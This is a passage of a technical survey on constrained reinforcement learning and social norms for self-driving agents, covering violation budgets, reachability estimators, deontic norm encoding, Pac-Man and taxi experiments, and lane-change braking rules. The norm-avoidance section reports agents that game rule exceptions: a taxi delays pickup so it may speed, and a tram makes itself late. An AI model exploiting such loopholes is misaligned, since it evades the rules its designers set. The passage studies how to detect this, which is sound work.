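For a budget of k violations on every run, the agent can add the remaining budget to the state and learn a barrier B(s,k,a). It then needs a separate barrier for each value of k. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano and colleagues replace these with one number per pair, the minimal budget k*(s,a). This is the smallest budget with which some policy is certain to stay within its limit after action a in state s:

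k*(s,a) = max over possible s′ of [ 1[damage is possible on the way to s′] + minₐ′ k*(s′,a′) ]

The maximum accounts for the worst outcome, and the minimum accounts for the agent's best response to it. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the ego vehicle's lane, and the only way past takes two seconds on the wrong side of a solid line. Each second on the wrong side counts as one violation, while waiting behind the lorry counts as none, so k* is 2 for passing and 0 for waiting. An action mask leaves both actions available when the remaining budget is 2, but removes passing when it is 1.

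An agent that knows the possible transitions can compute k* by starting from 0 everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly. The starting point matters because adding the same constant to every value of k* gives another solution of the equation. Castellano and colleagues prove that starting from 0 leads to k*.

The left-or-right example from the section on budgets shows how this kind of budget differs from a limit on the average. With a budget of five, the best policy causes exactly five units of damage on every run. A policy with an average limit of five goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. It causes more than five units of damage in (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, of runs, and ends another 17% without collecting a reward.

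### What a clean record proves

As with the slot machines, one violation is enough to rule out a pair under a zero budget, but no number of clean trials can clear it. If a pair has a violation probability of 0.001, the chance of 3,000 trials without a violation is

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Ruling out a violation probability of q with 95% confidence takes about 3/q trials without a violation, or about three million trials for a probability of one in a million. The remaining 5% is the chance that a pair with violation probability q passes the test. The chance that a pair which has passed is unsafe also depends on how common unsafe pairs are.

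The chance of a miss grows with the number of pairs. If 300 pairs each have a violation probability of 0.001, then after 3,000 trials of each, about 15 will still have a clean record. Keeping the chance of missing any of them below 5% takes about 8,700 trials per pair. For the minimal budget, the agent has to observe every possible transition, not just the violations. Castellano and colleagues show that the following number of samples per pair is enough:

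N ≥ (1/μ) log( 2|S|²|A| / δ )

where μ is the smallest nonzero probability of a transition, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance of a miss. For 100 states, three actions, μ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, N is about 14,000, or 4.2 million samples in all.

A single violation is conclusive only if the damage signal is always right. Suppose a faulty sensor reports damage on one in a thousand steps where none occurred. After 3,000 trials of a perfectly safe state-action pair, its barrier has a 95% chance of being −∞, and the update rule cannot reverse this. The error can also spread backwards, because once every action in a state has a barrier of −∞, every action that can lead to that state gets one too.

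One remedy is to set a small positive tolerance and apply Castellano and colleagues' statistical test from the slot-machine problem. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, machines with a damage rate of up to 0.5% are acceptable, and the test may discard 5% of those. The bound on the average number of pulls needed to detect a machine above the tolerance is then about 1,540. At zero tolerance, detecting a machine with a damage rate above 1% takes at most 100 pulls on average.

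### Neural estimates of the worst margin

The motorway car rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so a table entry for each pair is of little use. A neural network instead takes the speeds and distances as inputs and outputs an estimate, so what the agent learns about a 30 m gap also affects its estimate for 31 m.

Yu and colleagues' reachability-constrained learning trains a network, F(s,a), to estimate the worst future margin. Training requires the signed margin h at every step, so a binary label is not enough. Each update moves F(s,a) towards the discounted worst margin from the previous section, but uses the current policy's next action instead of the best one.

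A second network produces a multiplier λ(s) for each state, because the constraint applies to every starting state separately. The policy maximises Q(s,a) − λ(s)F(s,a). Where the rules can be kept, the multiplier should settle at a finite value. Where they can't, F stays positive and the multiplier rises to a preset cap. The reward then has little effect on the policy, and the agent tries to minimise the worst violation.

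Yu and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy in finite, deterministic problems if the estimates of F and Q change faster than the policy and the policy changes faster than the multiplier. They note that their experiments depart from the proof because the states are continuous, the smoothness of the networks is unknown, and training stops after a limited number of steps.

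In one experiment, a simulated drone had to follow a circle of radius 1 around a point at height 1 while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. The circle extends beyond both limits, so the drone had to leave it at the top and bottom. The trained policy stayed within the limits and otherwise followed the circle closely. A policy based on a control barrier function also avoided violations, but only by flying back and forth horizontally. Policies trained with a fixed penalty or with a multiplier on the discounted binary cost earned higher returns but committed many violations.

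These results are averages over five training runs, and every test started from a position where hovering would have been safe. They also cover only the finished policy. There are more violations early in training because the method explores the boundary of the feasible region.

The worst future margin is hard to use when outcomes are random, because safe outcomes can offset violations in the average. Suppose this margin is −5 (safe) with probability 0.9 and 1 (a violation) with probability 0.1. The average is −4.4, which suggests that the state is feasible, although one run in ten ends in a violation. A binary signal counts safe outcomes as 0 and violations as 1, so its average is 0.1, the probability of a violation.

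Ganai and colleagues also note that the worst margin gives a weak signal after a violation. A car that has strayed onto the hard shoulder has the same worst margin whether it returns after one second or a minute, so the agent has no incentive to return sooner.

### Estimating the probability of a violation

Ganai and colleagues therefore train a network p(s) to estimate the probability of a violation now or later, which they call the reachability estimation function. It needs only a binary signal. Training uses the recursion from the section on budgets with a discount factor added, so each update moves p(s) towards

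max{ 1[s is a violation], γ p(s′) }

When outcomes are random, the network averages over the next states it observes. Its output estimates the average of γᴺ, the constraint decay function from the previous section. This is not quite a probability because of the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in 100 steps gives p = 0.37.

Ganai and colleagues use p to weight two goals, collecting reward within the rules and keeping the discounted cost low, rather than to divide states into feasible and infeasible. The reward gets a weight of 1 − p and the cost a weight of λ(1 − p) + p, where λ is the multiplier. With λ = 10, a unit of cost counts as much as 10 units of reward at p = 0, 11 at p = 0.5 and 19 at p = 0.9, and at p = 1 the reward has no weight.

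p should estimate the safest policy's violation probability, not the current policy's, so Ganai and colleagues update p more slowly than the policy. In their tests, faster updates made p follow the current policy, while slower updates let the multiplier grow too large. Both changes lowered the reward.

The "safest" policy here is the one with the lowest discounted cost. In a feasible state, this policy has no violations. In other states, it may not be the policy with the lowest chance of any violation, since one long violation can cost more than several short ones on different runs.

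Ganai and colleagues compared their method with eight others on simulated robot tasks with up to 76 input values. In a task with a running robot, their method earned the highest reward of all the methods with constraints and had no violations. In a task where a robot must press buttons among moving obstacles, reachability-constrained learning earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. A multiplier method with a zero budget had few violations across the tasks, but its reward was close to zero.

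In another test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. They were never to touch the walls, and had to stay more than 0.5 m apart to avoid colliding, but preferably within 0.8 m to communicate. With the method by Ganai and colleagues, the drones avoided the walls and nearly always kept the minimum distance, but exceeded the 0.8 m limit while one waited for the other. With the other methods tested, the drones hit the wall.

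### Why a network needs a threshold

From a feasible state, the best possible value of p is exactly 0, but a network almost never outputs it. Training corrects the output in small steps, and a correction for one state also shifts the estimates for others. If the last layer limits the output to between 0 and 1, as is common for probabilities, the network can only approach 0. Errors also fade slowly. In a part of the state space without violations, the target for p is 0.99 times the network's estimate for the next state, so an initial value of 0.5 takes about 390 rounds of updates to fall below 0.01.

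With margins, the natural threshold is zero, because states well inside the feasible region have clearly negative values. Yu and colleagues use this threshold. A designer can be stricter and accept a state only if its estimate is at most −e. Every accepted state is then feasible if the network's error never exceeds e, but the designer rarely knows such a bound for a trained network.

Binary costs are never negative, so a feasible state has a value of exactly zero, and an action mask must accept estimates up to some positive ε to allow for error. If outcomes are deterministic and any violation that will happen occurs within N steps, an infeasible state has a value of at least γᴺ. Setting ε to γᴺ/2 then classifies every state correctly as long as the estimation error stays below γᴺ/2. For γ = 0.99, the permitted error is 0.30 if N is 50, but only 0.02 if N is 300.

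When outcomes are random, there is no such gap between feasible and infeasible states. A threshold of 0.05 allows states with a 5% risk of an immediate violation and, with γ = 0.99, states from which a violation is certain to follow in 300 steps.

The mask would also allow an action with a 1% crash risk every time it came up, and these risks add up over a drive, as the section on budgets showed. An exact barrier prevents this because its mask allows no risk.

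### Learning from fixed recordings

An agent that learns from recorded drives can apply the barrier update to each recorded step any number of times, but it can't try anything new. This makes the starting value of B = 0 a problem for untried actions. In a simulator, the agent may try such an action and will find out if the value was wrong, but with a fixed dataset the error remains.

Suppose every driver in the recordings brakes at (7, 4). No recorded step shows what happens if the car holds its speed, so B stays at 0 and the mask permits an action that leads to a crash. The same lack of data explains the example from *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, where a model trained without any violations predicted no cost for the unsafe action.

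The designer can instead start every pair at −∞ and accept only actions with a minimum number of clean trials. The deletion algorithm then runs on those actions and the next states in the recordings. At (7, 4) this leaves only braking. At (11, 4) it may also forbid holding speed, even though that is feasible, because no driver did it. The region is smaller than the true one, but some evidence supports every accepted action. The limits on what a clean record proves still apply when outcomes are random.

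Recordings of careful drivers also contain few violations for a network to learn from. If 10 steps in 10,000 are violations, a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001. Showing the network the violations more often gives them more weight but inflates the estimated probabilities. If half of the training examples are violations, the network learns a violation rate of 50% instead of 0.1%. The designer has to correct for this if the budget is positive.

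The 2026 method by Gelo and colleagues, described in the section on binary costs, also needs only a binary signal, but it doesn't identify the feasible region. It spreads the cost of a violation over earlier steps, so if a recorded drive from (11, 4) ends in a crash, the method may assign part of the cost to the first step, even though the car could still have stopped after it. The barrier update would leave that step at 0 if the recordings also contain a drive that brakes in time from the next state.

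## Social norms written as binary costs

In the braking model, physics determined whether the car had broken the rule. Social norms are harder to label because they have conditions and exceptions, they can conflict, and some apply only after someone has broken another norm. A label of 0 or 1 can still express most of this for a single step, but it leaves out information that matters over a whole drive.

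### From norm to label

Deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with obligation, distinguishes prohibitions, obligations and permissions, any of which can be conditional. The table shows how each translates into a cost for a single step.

| Norm | Example | The cost is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never make a U-turn | the action is a U-turn |
| Conditional prohibition | Do not move left if a faster car is close behind | the condition holds and the action is "left" |
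| Conditional obligation | Move right if an ambulance approaches from behind | the condition holds and the action is not "right" |
| Overriding permission | You may still move left to avoid a collision | the prohibition applies, no collision threatens and the action is "left" |

An obligation forbids every action except the one it names. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, derives these prohibitions with a theorem prover, a program that draws conclusions from rules. Because the rules make actions mutually exclusive, the program can start from a duty to move right and conclude that keeping the lane and moving left are forbidden.

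This works only if the duty names an action. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, give the example of a duty to make sure a child stays dry. Fulfilling it may require keeping the child indoors before it rains, as well as not splashing the child. A designer can assign a cost of 1 whenever the child is wet, but the agent must then work out which earlier actions prevent that, as in the braking model.

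Some norms can be met in more than one way. Suppose drivers must slow down or change lanes when they pass a broken-down car. Let c₁ be 1 for a driver who does not slow down and c₂ be 1 for a driver who does not change lanes. The cost is the product c₁c₂, because only a driver who does neither breaks the norm. If drivers had to do both, the cost would be max(c₁, c₂).

A permission has no cost of its own. It changes a label from 1 to 0 where a prohibition would otherwise apply. In Neufeld's example, drivers must not proceed at a red light, but may turn right if it is safe. To compute the label, a program also needs definitions of the terms, which deontic logic calls constitutive norms: turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe. The cost is then

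c = 1[ red light and proceeding and not (turning right and nothing within 1 m) ]

The cost function assigns 1 to driving straight through a red light. For turning right on red, it assigns 0 if the way is clear and 1 if a pedestrian is half a metre away.

A label of 0 can mean that the norm doesn't apply, that the agent complied, or that an exception covers what it did. An agent that only has to avoid violations doesn't need to distinguish these cases. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) records separately whether an exception has suspended the norm and whether the agent did what the norm otherwise forbids. Detecting an agent that creates exceptions for its own benefit requires both records.

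### Duties after a breach

Suppose the motorway car can also choose its speed, and two norms apply. The car must not cut in, and if it does, it must speed up until the gap behind it is 40 m again. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that arises only when someone breaks another norm. A binary cost can express it if the state includes a flag for a recent cut-in. The cost is 1 when the flag is set, the gap is below 40 m and the car does not speed up.

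Once an agent learns to meet a zero cost budget, it stops cutting in, so it no longer practises restoring the gap afterwards. If training episodes also end at the first violation, it gets no practice from its early mistakes either. A faulty sensor may still cause it to cut in on a real road, where it will not have been trained to restore the gap.

The designer can start some training episodes just after a cut-in and count violations from there. The original breach happened before the episode began, so a zero budget is usually feasible again. But the designer has to decide which breaches are worth practising and simulate each of them.

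The problem is harder when both norms concern the same decision. For example, a driver must not move left when the gap is too small, but one who does so anyway must at least indicate.

| Action | Cost for cutting in | Cost for not indicating | Single label | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move left with indicator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Move left without indicator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

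A single label for any violation gives the agent no reason to indicate when it moves left, whereas a count of the norms broken does. Neufeld acknowledges that the theorem-prover method has the single label's fault, since it gives the same penalty for moving left with or without indicating, and suggests penalties that grow with the number of norms broken.

A duty that applies after a breach is also easy to confuse with an exception. Hatschka and colleagues discuss three rules for holiday cottages: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. Away from the sea, having no fence breaks no norm, a white fence breaks one and a green fence breaks two. By the sea, all three are allowed. If a designer writes the rule about white fences as an exception ("no fence, unless it is white"), a white fence away from the sea gets zero cost, even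 though it breaks the original prohibition.

A count of violations depends on how the designer divides the rules into norms, as Ross's paradox illustrates. In standard deontic logic, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, because anyone who mails it does one of the two. If the designer counts both duties, burning the letter breaks one norm and leaving it on the desk breaks two, so the agent prefers burning it to leaving it. A single label treats both failures alike. A designer who counts violations therefore has to exclude implied norms.

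### Conflicts and priorities

When two norms conflict, every action may have a label of 1, as with the car between a lorry and a barrier. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2018) excludes such cases by assuming that every state has at least one permitted action. The alternative is to keep a separate label for each norm and minimise the labels in order of priority.

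Hatschka and colleagues encode social norms using answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that are consistent with the rules. They write each norm as a weak constraint, which the solver may break for a penalty. This is effectively a binary cost with a weight and a priority level. The solver first minimises the total weight of broken norms at the highest priority level, then does the same at each lower level.

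In one example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child has to go to hospital. The duty to help the child is at level 3 and the promise is at level 2, so the solver chooses the hospital. When there are more norms, the designer only has to state which norms outrank which. Norms that outrank nothing go to the lowest level, norms that outrank only those go to the next, and so on.

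A reinforcement learning agent also has to consider later violations. In Alcaraz's system, it learns one Q-function for violations and another for reward. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of these. In this example, a self-driving taxi wants to pick up a customer:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
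| Drive to a parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If every action led to a violation, the taxi could still choose an action, because the method minimizes the number of violations rather than requiring zero.

Someone has to supply the order of priority. Dargasz's robot learns it from a human or program that corrects its decisions. For example, it could learn to rank rescuing a drowning person above not pushing anyone off the bridge. It would then push someone into the water to reach the drowning person, which Dargasz considers arguably justifiable. Many people would probably want a more detailed ranking.

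A strict order also means that no number of minor violations can outweigh a major one. Hatschka and colleagues suggest weighting norms at the same level, so that three minor norms with a weight of 1 each can balance a major norm with a weight of 3. But the designer must then decide how many violations of one norm equal a violation of another, which separate constraints were meant to avoid.

Small estimation errors can also change which action the agent chooses. If it expects 0.001 violations from one action and 0.002 from another, a strict order rules out the second, whatever the difference in reward. Alcaraz therefore adds a tolerance δ. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1 and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. A strict order selects the action with reward 10, while a tolerance of 0.3 allows the one with reward 15. However, the tolerance applies to every decision, so ten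 decisions that each add 0.2 expected violations lead to two violations on average.

Neufeld points out another problem with resolving conflicts by priority. In the theorem-prover method, an action that follows the higher norm counts as fully compliant, so the agent has no reason to avoid the conflict. That is reasonable for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but less so for a car that could have stayed out of the gap between the lorry and the barrier. Counting the lower norm as broken gives the car a reason to stay out, but it also penalises the parent. Neufeld leaves open how to tell the two cases apart.

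### Exceptions to exceptions

A norm with exceptions also needs an order of priority, since its exceptions can have exceptions. Suppose drivers must not stop on the road, but taxis may, unless there is a parking space nearby. Alcaraz represents such rules as a graph of arguments that attack one another. "It is a taxi" attacks the prohibition, and "there is parking nearby" attacks "it is a taxi".

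The program accepts every argument that has no attacker, rejects the arguments that those attack, and repeats this with the arguments that remain. If there is parking nearby, it accepts "there is parking nearby" and rejects "it is a taxi". No remaining argument attacks the prohibition, so stopping has a cost of 1. If there is no parking nearby, the program accepts "it is a taxi", which defeats the prohibition, and stopping has a cost of 0.

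Neufeld uses defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule or an explicit exception blocks them. Either method still produces a binary label for each norm, but people can trace the reasons for it. But the designer has to write out the facts, definitions and attacks, and a program has to evaluate them during training. Alcaraz found that a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds to evaluate. Over two million training steps, that comes to more than three hours for each norm.

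Alcaraz's graphs can include arguments from several parties, such as a taxi company and the police. If two arguments attack each other, the system uses a ranking of the parties to decide between them. If the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict, the system treats the norm as not in force. For a safety rule, a designer may prefer to treat the norm as in force by default.

### The Pac-Man experiments

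Most tests of these methods use variants of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a special pellet, the player can eat ghosts for extra points. The "vegan" variant forbids eating any ghost, and the "vegetarian" variant forbids eating only the blue ones.

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues built a normative supervisor, an action mask that uses a theorem prover to remove forbidden moves. If every move is forbidden, it selects the least bad one. Neufeld's 2022 work also uses the theorem prover during training, penalizing each forbidden move through a second reward signal. The table shows results from 1,000 test games in a maze of 5 × 3 cells with one ghost, after 9,000 training games.

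| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Mask only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Training and mask | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The agent with only a mask did badly because it had learned to play without one. Neufeld compares it to a car that identifies a road as private only on reaching it and has to turn back. An agent that trains with the norms can choose another route from the start. But without the mask, that agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Adding the mask reduced the number to one, so nearly all of these violations were avoidable. The agent ate the remaining ghost because it reached the special pellet and collided with the ghost at the same moment.

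A weighted sum of reward and penalties gave the same results as a strict order of priority. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the ghost, the agent ate 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as without norms.

The two methods gave different results in a larger maze, where the agent estimated values from a few features of the game. With a strict order, Pac-Man never left its starting position, because it could not break a norm there. With a weighted sum, it won 91.9% of games and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 for an agent with only a mask. Neufeld concludes that training works better than the mask here, but a difference of nine ghosts could easily be chance.

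The agent in the larger maze also ignored a new permission to eat blue ghosts. One of its features counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour, so the agent could not learn a norm that depended on colour. With separate features for blue and orange ghosts, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

Hatschka and colleagues replaced the supervisor's theorem prover with weak constraints and compared their results with the original's published figures. Both systems worked as masks, and each variant was tested on 1,000 games.

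| Variant | Mask | Games won | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Theorem prover | 90.7% | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegan | Weak constraints | 91.2% | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Vegetarian | Theorem prover | 94.0% | 0.010 | 0.790 |
| Vegetarian | Weak constraints | 90.6% | 0.001 | 0.788 |

The vegan results are too close to separate the two systems. In the vegetarian variant, Pac-Man ate fewer forbidden ghosts under weak constraints but also won fewer games, probably because it would lose a game rather than eat a blue ghost. The weak constraints also ran faster, averaging under 7 seconds compared with about 10.

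Hatschka and colleagues then tested norms that depend on what Pac-Man has already done. Pac-Man must never eat a blue ghost, must not eat an orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. The program records that Pac-Man has eaten a ghost and uses this in every later decision. Pac-Man ate 0.002 blue and 0.043 orange ghosts per game and won 89.9% of games. In this case, the mask needs no training to handle a duty that arises after a breach, because it computes the duty from the rules at each step.

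### Potholes and taxis

In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) describe a system that learns readable rules from expert drives. It looks for actions that the agent prefers but the experts never take, and generalises them into rules. In a traffic simulator, it learned that cars must stay on the road and enter a junction only on a green light. Deane and Ray then added expert drives on a larger map where a pothole blocked the road, so a car that could never leave the road would have been stuck.

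Symplex penalizes rule violations, with larger penalties for newer rules. After learning not to drive into a pothole, the agent left the road to drive around it because leaving the road had the smaller penalty. This demonstration has no performance figures, and its outcome depends on the order in which the system learned the rules. If it had learned about the pothole first, leaving the road would have had the larger penalty, and the agent might have driven into the pothole.

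The agent still receives a penalty for the detour, so Symplex treats the exception as a conflict. A person can instead direct the rule learner towards a rule that includes the exception, "stay on the road unless there is a pothole ahead", so that the detour incurs no penalty.

Alcaraz tested the Pinocchio system on a taxi in a 10 × 10 grid. The taxi had to take a passenger to a building without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road, though the norms against speeding and stopping had exceptions. For each norm, the system's compliance function returns −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, which is the binary cost with its sign reversed. After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without violating a norm. It lost two points because its state did not show exactly when its working day began, which affected where it was allowed to stop.

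In another version of the task, the taxi could take a shortcut across a short stretch of pavement. The taxi with a strict order of priority did not take it, while a taxi allowed one violation did and earned more. These tests compare two versions of the same system, so they show that it works on a small task but not that it is better than other methods.

### Norm avoidance

In a third version of the task, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi picked up a passenger. The taxi waited until evening, because a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late and was allowed to speed. It committed no violations. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, in which the agent changes the facts so that a norm no longer applies, then does what the norm normally forbids.

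No limit on violations can prevent norm avoidance, since the cost is 0 at every step. In another of Alcaraz's examples, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, falls behind and then speeds. Similarly, if a lockdown exempts dog walkers, someone may adopt a dog to go out. Alcaraz would not forbid that, because people have a right to adopt dogs, but argues that artificial agents have no such rights and should behave ideally.

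Alcaraz excuses an agent for using an exception in two cases. In the first, something else caused the exception and the agent could not reach its goal by following the norm. In the second, the exception arose while the agent was pursuing a legitimate goal by permitted means, and the agent could not have reached that goal without causing it. The formal definition requires both cases to hold at once, but the worked examples make sense only if one is enough.

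The system also has to determine whether the agent caused the exception. For each norm n, it learns a function Q_D(s,a,n), which is 0 if no exception is expected after action a and −1 if one is certain. The agent is responsible if another action would have made the exception less likely:

maxₓ Q_D(s,x,n) > Q_D(s,a,n)

For the tram, leaving on time has a value of 0 and waiting has a value of −1. A tram that waits is therefore responsible for being late. The system records this and counts later speeding against the tram, even though speeding is ordinarily labeled 0.

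Q_D is the lowest value expected at any future step, rather than a sum over time. An exception can last for many steps, so a sum would be larger for longer trips, and the agent would seem responsible just for taking a longer route.

Alcaraz tested three ways of using this information on six small decision problems. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of them. The simplest method first minimises violations, then minimises normally forbidden behaviour that is allowed only because of an exception the agent caused, and only then maximises reward. It was correct in four. In one of its failures, a road was blocked and cars were allowed to use the pavement. The agent had not caused the blockage, so it drove on the pavement although a detour was available.

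The second method also prioritises reaching goals, and then following norms even when they are switched off. It took the detour and was correct in five of the six problems. It failed on the one in which a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than its ideal amount from a shared pool. A household that gives some of its energy to neighbours meets this condition for a good reason, but the method still did not let it buy. The third method allows for legitimate goals of this kind and was correct in all six.

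Alcaraz designed these problems around the definition and decided which behaviour was correct, so the results show that the third method implements the definition, but not that most people would agree with it. Alcaraz accepts that some people may prefer the second method's answer in the electricity example.

The responsibility test is also very strict. Suppose one route has a 1% chance of being blocked and a faster one has a 2% chance. If a car takes the faster route and finds it blocked, it counts as responsible for the exception. Learned values are rarely exactly equal, so small errors can make the agent seem responsible for almost anything. A tolerance would help, but someone has to choose its size. Alcaraz adds that the test doesn't cover agents that work together, each creating exceptions for the other.

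The simplest remedy is to rewrite the exception so that the tram may speed only if it is late for reasons beyond its control. The state then has to record how long the tram waited at each stop. Alcaraz doubts that designers can foresee every such loophole. Rewriting works for loopholes that someone has noticed, but people have to watch the trained agent's behavior as well as count its violations to find them.

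### When expectations change

The norms so far have been fixed. But a social norm exists because people expect certain behaviour of one another and object when they don't get it, and these expectations differ between places and change over time. If drivers in a busy city routinely accept gaps of 25 m, a car that waits for a 40 m gap may never change lanes, and the drivers stuck behind it will object.

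Alkoby and colleagues treat a norm as a classifier that sorts each state-action pair as acceptable or unacceptable. They assume that each team of people has its own classifier, which the agent has to learn from the team's reactions. People use one channel to tell the agent how effective an action was and another to tell it whether the action was unacceptable. The agent then uses the learned classifier as an action mask.

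The test task is a version of Tetris in which several players take turns placing coloured blocks. All players aim to clear rows, but each likes or dislikes having certain colours next to each other. A move is unacceptable under one social code if it makes the team as a whole worse off, and under another if it harms any teammate. A move that gives one player 5 points of satisfaction and takes 2 from another is therefore acceptable only under the first code. The board and the move are the same in either case, so a cost c(s,a) based on them alone can't be right for both codes.

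One solution is to include the context in the state. If the state includes the country, a cost function can apply a keep-right rule in France and a keep-left rule in Britain. In the Pinocchio system, the state can also include a switch for each norm, which an operator sets to "on", "off" or "let the system decide". In one test, the switch required the taxi to obey the speed limit in 10% of the cases where an exception would have applied, and the taxi learned to follow the switch. So an operator can change the status of a known norm without retraining the agent. A new norm still requires retraining, because the agent has never learned to follow it.

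The other solution is for the agent to keep learning. Suppose it estimates the probability that people will object to an action, moving the estimate 5% of the way towards 1 when someone objects and 5% of the way towards 0 when someone doesn't. If an accepted action becomes unacceptable and everyone objects, the estimate rises from 0 to above 0.5 after 14 objections. At a rate of 0.5%, this takes 139 objections. A higher rate lets the agent adapt faster but also makes it more sensitive to a few unusual complaints.

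An agent that learns only from reactions to its own behaviour will notice when a norm becomes stricter, but not when it is relaxed. Once it classifies an action as unacceptable, it stops taking that action and gets no further reactions to it. To learn that the norm has relaxed, it has to ask people or infer the norm from other drivers. Even that may mislead it, because people don't hold humans and artificial agents to the same moral standards, according to a study Alcaraz cites.

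Relearning can also teach the agent bad habits. Alkoby and colleagues' agent adopts its team's norms without evaluating them, so among drivers who all follow too closely, it would learn to do the same. Alkoby and colleagues limit their method to norms whose violation causes no real harm and hold that harmful actions should be forbidden outright. The required gap for a lane change depends partly on custom and partly on safety, so a designer could let it follow local custom but never fall below the distance the car behind needs to brake.

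## Lane-change rules that take account of surrounding vehicles

The room a driver needs to brake depends on the speeds of both cars, so the fixed 40 m gap in the earlier examples is too long for some lane changes and too short for others. A better rule is based on how hard the driver behind would have to brake.

### A rule for the gap behind

The ego vehicle is in the right lane at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and could move left. A faster car is 30 m behind it in the left lane, at 45 m/s (162 km/h). If the driver of that car brakes at a steady b m/s², the car takes 15/b seconds to slow to 30 m/s and gains 15²/(2b) metres on the ego vehicle in that time. This distance has to fit into the gap g, so the driver must brake at no less than

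b_req = (v_behind − v_ego)² / (2g) = 15² / (2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s²

If the car behind is not faster, b_req is 0. Each limit on b_req gives a binary cost:

c_safety(s,a) = 1[ a = left and b_req > 4 ]

c_courtesy(s,a) = 1[ a = left and b_req > 2 ]

The limits of 4 and 2 m/s² are illustrative. For comparison, a car can brake at about 9 m/s² at most.

| Gap behind | Required braking | Safety label | Courtesy label |
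|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.88 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m | 3.75 m/s² | 0 | 1 |
| 28 m | 4.02 m/s² | 1 | 1 |

The lane change breaks the safety rule below 28.1 m and the courtesy rule below 56.3 m, so at 30 m it is safe but inconsiderate. With two labels, the designer can set a budget of zero for safety violations and a small positive budget for courtesy violations, so that the car can still get past an obstacle in dense traffic.

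The labels are sensitive to speed because the formula squares the speed difference. If the car behind is travelling at 45.5 m/s instead of 45 m/s, the required braking at a distance of 30 m rises to just over 4 m/s² and the safety label changes.

The rule also allows gaps that are too small when the speed difference is small. If the car behind is only 1 m/s faster, a gap of 12.5 cm satisfies the safety limit. Adding a minimum gap fixes this. The formula assumes that the other driver reacts instantly. With a reaction time of one second, the faster car in the example closes 15 m of the gap before it starts to brake, and must then brake twice as hard, at 7.5 m/s².

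The same formula applies to the vehicle ahead in the left lane, except that the ego vehicle is the one that has to brake. The label for moving left is the logical OR of the two vehicles' labels.

### What the state must contain

In *Provably Safe and Smooth Lane Changes in Mixed Traffic*, Naumann, Königshof and Stiller relate the safety of a lane change to four vehicles, without considering lane changes by other cars. The state in the running example already contains the distance and speed of each vehicle.

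| Vehicle | Why the rules need it |
|---|---|
| Ahead in the present lane | The ego vehicle must be able to brake behind it while it waits for a gap |
| Behind in the present lane | The ego vehicle may have to abandon the change and return in front of it |
| Ahead in the target lane | The ego vehicle must be able to brake behind it after the change |
| Behind in the target lane | Its driver may have to brake for the ego vehicle |

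A car in the middle of three lanes has two possible target lanes and therefore six such vehicles. *Convergent Harmonious Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a state of this kind, with each vehicle's relative position and speed and a flag for whether it is present. The state covers 80 m ahead but only 20 m behind, so it would miss the faster car in the example. That car's flag would be 0, as on an empty road, and a program that treated 0 as "no car" would give moving left a cost of 0 under both rules. Applying the courtesy limit at a speed difference of 15 m/s requires a view of at least 57 m behind.

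Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, represent traffic as a grid covering 60 m ahead and 30 m behind in three lanes. Each row is 2 m long, so gaps of 28 m and 30 m are only one row apart, although they have different safety labels.

A lane change also takes time, around four seconds according to Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023) in *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*. An agent that decides once a second therefore makes several decisions during the change, and the state has to record how far the change has progressed. In the system by Yang, Li and colleagues, the action "keep" continues a lane change that is already under way, so it would be wrong to label it as staying in the lane.

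### The MOBIL model

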